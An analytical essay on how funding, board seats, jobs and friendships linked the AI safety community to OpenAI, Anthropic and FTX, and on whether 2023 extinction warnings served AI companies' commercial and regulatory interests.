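In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation expected to gain more from this partnership than from what the money would pay for. It wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety, better careers for people who worked on AI safety, and more legitimacy for the field. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

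Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements between them. Its grant to OpenAI can't explain why their views converged, since Sutskever and Musk had privately agreed more than a year earlier that OpenAI should become less open.

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all of this. It also wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations largely from its technical advisers' views, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication. The disclosures allowed readers to discount the foundation's judgement but did not provide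 an independent assessment.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI as money, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement, and that each side was validating the other. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His premise looks weaker now, because the $30 million, if Open Philanthropy paid it in full, was up to a third of what OpenAI says it received from donors other than Musk. OpenAI needed the money, though it may have wanted the endorsement as well.

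Open Philanthropy sensibly chose to judge the partnership by whether it had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky later said that the board seat had let the foundation help with governance at a crucial early time. Outsiders can't easily check this, because directors do much of their persuading in private.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects, it wrote reasonable passages about half the time.

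OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, for fear that people would use them "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that others could reproduce its work. It also invited interested readers to apply for jobs.

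Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. They also complained that they could not verify results because OpenAI had withheld the model. People in AI policy mostly approved of withholding it, and CSET thought the discussion was a step in the right direction. CSET had a conflict of interest, because it was founded that year with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, whose director sat on OpenAI's board, but it reported the critics' case fairly.

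EFF, an American digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2 but objected to how it did so, warning that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried risks. Others thought the alarm had some basis. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a model's output for a single plausible sentence in late 2016, and described being shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

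OpenAI then released the model in stages so that there would be time between releases to study its risks and benefits, as its staff explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
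| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In August OpenAI said that misuse of the third version, or a partner's findings, might still change its plan to release the fourth. Meanwhile, several outsiders fully or partly reproduced the model. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and other researchers.

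When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda by adapting it themselves for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over the previous nine months does little to show that the original fear was baseless, because OpenAI had withheld the largest model from the public for that whole period.

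The critics had reason to be suspicious, because the announcement attracted a great deal of attention a month before OpenAI unveiled its for-profit arm. Nobody has produced evidence that the company planned the two together, and there is some evidence that the announcement was not a stunt. Sutskever had written his private email on openness three years earlier, and OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The researchers probably meant what they wrote and also enjoyed the attention.

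OpenAI's caution in early 2019 lost it some goodwill among researchers but no revenue, because it had no product to sell. In 2020 it began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, and kept the model itself private. Secrecy now suited its business as well as its stated fears, so outsiders could no longer infer much about its motives from its decision to keep a model private.

### Anthropic, FTX and the collapse of 2022

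Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, helped found Anthropic in early 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined the Amodeis there, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). They left because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough about safety, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI.

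On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, of $124 million. Tallinn led the round, which included Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the technology investor James McClave and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to research on AI risk, now owned shares in a company that planned to build large AI systems. Because the company described itself as doing safety research, they could see the investment as a continuation of their giving, but they also stood to profit from it.

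Anthropic announced its second round, for $580 million, in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh joined it. FTX invested $500 million, according to ABI, an association of American bankruptcy professionals, which dates the investment to 2021. If all of that money was part of the second round, FTX supplied 86% of the round and 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

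Bankman-Fried also gave money away through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only about $20 million, less than the $34 million that went to effective altruism. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, advised it. Fortune (2022) reported that Longview, which received $15 million from the fund, listed both men as advisers on its website.

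The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. According to ABI, some recipients tried to repay the money before anyone could order them to. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In early 2024 a judge allowed FTX to sell its stake of about 7.8% in Anthropic, whose shares had risen steeply.

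This episode shows how badly people who specialised in unlikely disasters could misjudge someone they knew, though it doesn't show that Bankman-Fried influenced what Anthropic believed or published. When Oliver Habryka explained why he was closing the shared offices he ran for safety researchers, he wrote that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and that he was only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been with the leaders of FTX. Many in the community believed that the future depends on the character of whoever runs the leading company. If they were right, this difficulty in judging character is a serious weakness.

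### How the ties could affect beliefs

A donor can change which questions a field studies without changing anybody's mind. When a donor announces topics, researchers already interested in them get salaries, and their papers and students make those topics look established to the next donor. The Future Fund published a list of its interests, with examples of projects it might support, and gave applicants three weeks to apply. It funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications, about 4%. It also gave over 100 people budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars to grant to others at their discretion, subject to a quick check by its staff. It kept the names of these people private.

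These figures show that a small staff chose among many proposals using criteria it had written, but not what the rejected applicants would have studied or whether the successful ones would have found money elsewhere. The fund's staff expected that most of the best projects they had found themselves would have been funded anyway. The same uncertainty applies to Open Philanthropy's later support for fellows in congressional offices and to the donations that Anthropic's founders and staff have made since 2025.

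Jobs can have a stronger effect than grants because they last longer and surround people with colleagues. 80,000 Hours, a careers service for effective altruists, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. After ChatGPT came out, a critic complained to its staff that some of these jobs were in IT support or product engineering, and that the service did not warn applicants about the companies' part in a race to build AGI. The service removed one listing and changed little else.

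So a respected adviser steered people who worried about AI towards the companies building it. The claim that the jobs then changed their views is an inference, though a reasonable one. Employees have a salary and friends to lose, and people with the strongest objections tend to leave or never apply. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that contracts also limit what employees may say about the company, in some cases for life after they leave. Outsiders therefore hear less criticism than exists, whether or not anyone inside has changed their mind.

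Companies can also reward restraint with access. A researcher who is allowed to test a company's unreleased models or talk to its leaders has a reason to raise complaints in private, because the company can withdraw that access. OpenAI gave selected partners the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. One partner, the Middlebury team, spoke publicly about the model's dangers, but it risked little by doing so because its findings supported OpenAI's reasons for caution. A finding that embarrassed the company would have been a better test of whether access discourages public criticism. It is also unclear why Leahy changed his mind. He did what OpenAI wanted after speaking to it, but he may have found its arguments convincing, and CSET reported no inducement.

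Friendship and status make doubts hard to voice even when nobody makes threats. If Karnofsky had decided in 2018 that the OpenAI grant was a mistake, he would have had to say so to his partner's brother, who had been his housemate and was one of his foundation's advisers. Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests that most people would find this hard. No record shows that Karnofsky had such doubts, and Hoffman's essay shows that some people in the same circles were willing to criticise the grant within weeks.

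Some second-hand evidence suggests that people treat funders differently. When the Future Fund kept the names of its outside grant-makers private, supporters of the policy argued that a publicly known grant-maker would suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. One supporter reported that a former grant-maker had quit partly because of the flattery.

### Ngo's argument about power

Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors people who share its worries for jobs and grants, keeps some research secret, recruits students and tries to shape the values of AI systems. Ngo did not call its members selfish, and he granted that nobody gets anything done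 without some power. But he thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their results, sees the problem as urgent and focuses on elites.

Ngo's second claim was that societies resist people who want power for good reasons as well as those who want it for themselves, because outsiders can't see motives and the two groups often behave alike. His examples included anger at companies that withhold models, hostility to billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He expected the struggle for control over AI to get harder as more people realised what that control was worth, including people much better at winning such struggles. He advised the safety community to inform the public, to build institutions that prevent any group from gaining too much control, and to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than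 whether they already worry about AI.

Several readers replied that Ngo's own employer, OpenAI, was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and would benefit if the safety community lost influence. Ngo had not mentioned his job at first, and added a note about it. One critic suspected a selection effect, in which the people who stay at OpenAI are those who sincerely hold views that suit it. The same effect could operate among donors and campaigners.

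Another reader doubted the comparison with other movements, arguing that environmentalists have also tried to reorganise society, courted elites and warned of deadlines, and that any campaign that imposes costs on an industry will provoke a backlash. Ngo answered that he had written "most" other groups, not all. He conceded that such movements are hard to compare, and neither side had measurements.

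A third dispute was over Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act. Some readers thought it was the most extreme bid for power possible. Others replied that urging a government to act does not put the person urging it in charge.

Ngo's description fits the OpenAI grant well. Open Philanthropy wrote that it sought influence over the company, legitimacy for its cause and a better position to promote its ideas, as one would expect of a foundation with its beliefs. The comparison with other movements remains unproven, but his point about outsiders does not depend on it. Outsiders need signals that require a sacrifice, such as giving up a board seat or paying for research likely to contradict the donor.

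### Safety-washing and the case for working inside

People who accuse companies of safety-washing say that safety teams help promote the company. They argue that having a safety team reassures politicians who might otherwise impose stricter rules, and attracts idealistic engineers who would not join an ordinary technology firm. On this view, the teams help the company in these ways whether or not the researchers are sincere. Sincere researchers may even be more useful to the company, because outsiders believe them.

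A company can also make a promise that sounds larger than it is. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. A sceptic pointed out that developers had been increasing the computing power they used for training about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's total would be 4.2⁴ ≈ 311 times as large after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.2 / 311, or about 0.06% of the total. The growth rate may not hold for one company, and the pledged computing power was very useful to researchers in 2023.

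Defenders of working inside AI companies say that safety staff learn what is happening at the frontier and can influence colleagues they see every day. They say these staff can also record internal warnings, blow the whistle on reckless conduct, and be ready to act if the company's politics shift toward safety. Critics reply that commercial pressure usually shifts those politics in the opposite direction, and ask when safety staff will start to resist if they have not already.

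The record up to 2022 supports parts of both positions. Staff who worried about misuse delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months, so they did influence OpenAI, although the delay did the company little harm. About two years after the GPT-2 announcement, several of its signatories had left to start a competitor. If they left over safety, as they have said, they had concluded that they could not change OpenAI enough from within. A critic who accuses a company of safety-washing needs to show that it would have trained and released the same models at the same time without its safety staff. That requires internal records, which companies seldom publish.

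### What safety researchers count as mistakes

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 people who worked on AI safety, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked whether the movement had made any big mistakes, nine said it relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular, and some of them said it had dismissed researchers who study present harms such as racism and the concentration of power.

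Five respondents thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, because concern about safety had helped create three companies that were now racing each other. Daniel Filan compared this to a world in which people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had made politicians pay attention. Three respondents complained that the safety community was too close to the companies, and four that its members deferred too much to a few leaders. Adam Gleave said the community's record had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world, and wanted more voices independent of corporate interests, for example in universities.

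Holly Elmore made the harshest criticism. She said people in AI safety had persuaded themselves that the technical work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world, and that many had hoped to solve the problem through "elite shady back-room deals" with the companies instead of public politics. Three respondents agreed at least that the movement had underrated public opinion and legislation.

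These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about every topic, and someone who never mentioned the companies may still have disliked them. The sample was also not representative. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, and at least one respondent, Ngo, worked for a company under discussion. Even so, the interviews are evidence against the strongest version of the capture charge, that money and friendship had silenced the community. Its members criticised the companies, their own leaders and each other, many of them under their own names. The interviews do not rule out the weaker version, because people can see a conflict of interest and still work within it. Filan thought it hard to tell whether the movement should influence companies from the inside or put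 pressure on them from outside, as environmentalists mostly do with oil companies.

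## 2023: the extinction warnings and the dispute over who gained

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 spread the argument about AI risk from research institutes to newspapers and parliaments. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the danger of AI with that of nuclear war. Companies rarely describe their own products this way, and critics soon asked what these companies gained from it.

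### Two public warnings

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Elon Musk had pledged $10 million in 2015. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and if the laboratories did not stop quickly, governments should force them to. By late March, when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000.

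Besides extinction, the letter's signers worried about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and they wanted watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter's first reference was a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of existing language models. Even so, researchers who study present harms complained that the letter gave too much weight to speculative ones, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts.

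No leading laboratory paused, and the executives who signed the letter did not stop either. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) treats this as a sign of duplicity. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making. The charge is partly unfair, because the letter proposed a joint pause, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind without slowing anyone else. But signing required very little sacrifice, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while its rivals caught up. Executives whose companies trailed OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to sign, whether or not they feared the technology. Musk founded a rival, xAI, that year.

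On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. In the release, the center also said that people must deal with the harm AI already does. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

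The signers of this sentence did not ask for a law, a pause or spending, so signing it was less risky for a chief executive than signing the March letter. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed that letter. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline the same day this sentence was released whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

Two weeks earlier, on 16 May, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities", The Washington Times (2023) reported. He wanted an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He also said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such models, which according to GeekWire included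 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

In June, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that OpenAI had tried to weaken the AI Act, which the European Union was still negotiating. The Act puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and some drafts suggested that general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, belonged in that class. At a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff told European Commission officials that this worried them. That September they sent a seven-page white paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". They opposed an amendment that would have covered any system whose text or images could pass for human work. They also asked for exemptions in education and employment, for example when a company uses AI to draft a job description.

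The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave their makers a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, said, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that officials had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

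Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction as OpenAI. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) records that in October 2022 the US government warned the EU that full risk-management duties for every maker of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". Nobody has shown how much of the change OpenAI caused.

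The contrast with Altman's testimony is also less direct than it looks. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT, and Parliament's negotiators had already dropped general-purpose systems from the high-risk list by 26 April 2023, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Someone can consistently believe that GPT-3 needs light rules and that a far stronger successor needs a licence. That belief suits a company that sells the weaker model, however, because the strict rules would apply to products it has not yet released. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let officials turn them into a legal minimum. In May, Altman had also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

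### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the funder Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators who led work on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

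Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies. It gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy programme officer Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a stake.

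Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and he denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any return from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. That is hard to reconcile with an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the foundation valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

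Moskovitz's pledge addresses the accusation of greed, but a donor who doesn't seek profit may still favor a particular policy. Bordelon reports that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, circulated a detailed licensing proposal in April 2023. That spring, RAND, a think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the document was not final and said its funders did not influence its conclusions.

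The reporting shows that a funder with views about what Congress should do had a channel into Congress, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone there changed their mind. Martin Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, and Todd Young's said its fellow did little work on AI policy. After hearing Alstott and others testify, Senator Mitt Romney said their evidence had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened. Zwetsloot also fairly pointed out that Congress had few experts of its own, and that an office without one depends on lobbyists to explain the technology.

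### Publicity, licences and investment

Bristow and colleagues list the ways talk of extinction is supposed to benefit AI companies. One is that it helps them recruit, and early emails from OpenAI's founders support this claim. The others concern publicity, licences, distraction and investment. Each supposed benefit would harm a different group.

| Alleged gain | How talk of extinction would produce it | Who would lose |
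|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A machine that could end civilisation sounds extremely capable, so people want it | Customers who pay for abilities the product lacks |
| Licences | Frightened legislators license developers, and only large firms can bear the cost | Start-ups, open-source developers and their users |
| Distraction | Officials and journalists spend their limited time on future dangers | People whom existing systems misjudge, deceive or replace, and artists whose work they copy |
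| Investment | Investors expect enormous returns from so powerful a technology | Investors, if the promise fails, and the public, if the money speeds up a careless race |

The warnings certainly brought the companies publicity, which OpenAI had already been suspected of seeking in 2019 with its staged release of GPT-2. But nobody has separated the effect of the warnings on sales from the effect of ChatGPT itself, which anyone could try for free. Comparing AI with nuclear war also alarms customers, employees and regulators. Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear power industry always played down the danger of a catastrophe. He uses this to show how unusual the AI companies' behaviour is, but it also suggests that talk of catastrophe is normally bad for business. Newspapers gain from such talk more reliably, as Bristow and colleagues note, because alarming stories attract readers.

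The accusation about licences is better supported, because Altman publicly asked for them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Levine claimed instead that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms building less dangerous systems.

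Both could be right, depending on where the law sets the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $10 million a year. A company that spends $1 billion a year would give up 1% of its budget, and one that spends $20 million would give up half. If the law exempts everyone below a threshold that only the larger company has crossed, the smaller one pays nothing until it tries to catch up, and then the licence becomes a barrier. Levine was describing firms content to stay small, while Raji's complaint applies to firms that want to compete at the frontier.

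The companies disagreed about licensing. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Altman's enthusiasm for it later faded. In May 2025 he told senators that to succeed, Americans only had to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", a performance that Fortune (2025) called worlds away from his earlier one. By then OpenAI had more serious rivals than in 2023, so it would have had more reason to ask for licences if it wanted to shut them out. His change of position therefore counts against the theory that he wanted a barrier to entry, but it also makes his 2023 warnings seem less firmly held.

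Private funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite this figure and say there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear, which is the simpler explanation. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, became about eight times as valuable in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

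But investors may respond to a claim that usually accompanies the warning, that AI will soon do most human work. Greg Brockman described investors' appetite in early 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot have been responding to it. They were attracted by the belief that AGI might come soon, which an investor can hold without fearing extinction. A chief executive could raise money on the claim that AGI is near, even while telling investors that it is safe.

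### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Timnit Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion promoted by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The worry predates the companies' warnings. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (August 2022), some of the experts interviewed feared that stories about superintelligence would draw attention from more pressing problems.

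Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the argument in two premises. According to the first, extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads companies to frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that, if all this happens, the talk distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic of the argument has to reject at least one of them.

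They reject both. They write that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by minimising danger, as tobacco and energy companies did. Politicians also kept dealing with present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Nor does attention have to be fixed, because a legislator frightened by talk of extinction may take an interest in AI generally. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

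Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper's reasoning deserves close scrutiny. The fact that Newsom signed some bills doesn't show how many more he might have signed in a year without talk of extinction. The paper also ties the argument it disputes to four effects, which makes that argument easier to refute. A critic could drop all four and claim only that committees have a limited number of hearing days and spent several on extinction.

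Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

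Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated those harms lower. The table shows the effect of those headlines.

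| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
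| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to compensate.

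The headlines made AI seem somewhat more capable of catastrophe. They did not make it seem less capable of immediate harm, and in the first study they made it seem more capable. The only result that favours the critics is a fall of 0.42 points in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment. The fall did not reappear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. The published effect and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply that the true change in that study was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

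The experiment is good evidence of what people think just after reading a few headlines, but poor evidence about legislators and the press, whose time and space are limited. A survey participant can worry more about extinction without worrying any less about bias, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. Nobody in the experiment lost the chance to read about bias by reading about extinction, as real readers do if one kind of story replaces the other. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, made the same point about Congress when he told Politico that people in his field believe "we get one shot" before lawmakers lose interest. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not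 automatically take attention away from present ones.

Testing the claim about legislators would require counting hearings, bills and staff hours on each subject before and after May 2023, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings. The evidence so far is anecdotal and mixed. *Big bang, low bar* says the subject was discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril sees cause and effect there, though von der Leyen could have favoured voluntary rules for other reasons. At least some legislators heard the warnings and resisted them. The House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears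 were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also for AlgorithmWatch, make a more careful case than Kayser-Bril does. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory go together. But they object to multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because even a 1% chance then outweighs any harm to people alive today, and protecting human rights always comes second. They also argue that extinction is a comfortable risk for a company to discuss, since its profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't.

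The first objection applies to people who count future generations in this way, but a signatory could reach the same conclusion by counting only the eight billion people alive now. The second confuses the danger with the remedy. The risk of extinction may not affect a company's accounts, but a six-month halt to training would, and so would a licence that an agency could withdraw. An audit for bias might well cost less than either. Extinction warnings suit a company as long as they lead to statements, summits and voluntary promises, but become expensive if they lead to measures such as a halt or licensing.

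### Whether companies invented the danger

The strongest version of the accusation is that the technology industry invented the risk of extinction for its own purposes. The heads of the largest firms have mostly played down that risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos said people had overhyped the idea of an AI overlord. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation and did not answer the question. Musk is the clear exception, though Sundar Pichai of Google has mentioned that humanity might lose control of AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the May statement. Still, if the industry had agreed to spread fear, it would probably not have left the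 warnings to three of its smaller members.

This doesn't clear OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind of self-interest, because their interests differed from those of the largest technology companies. In 2023, Microsoft already had customers for its other products and didn't need anyone to believe in AGI, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars to build it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it could profit from Altman's warnings even as its own chief executive dismissed them.

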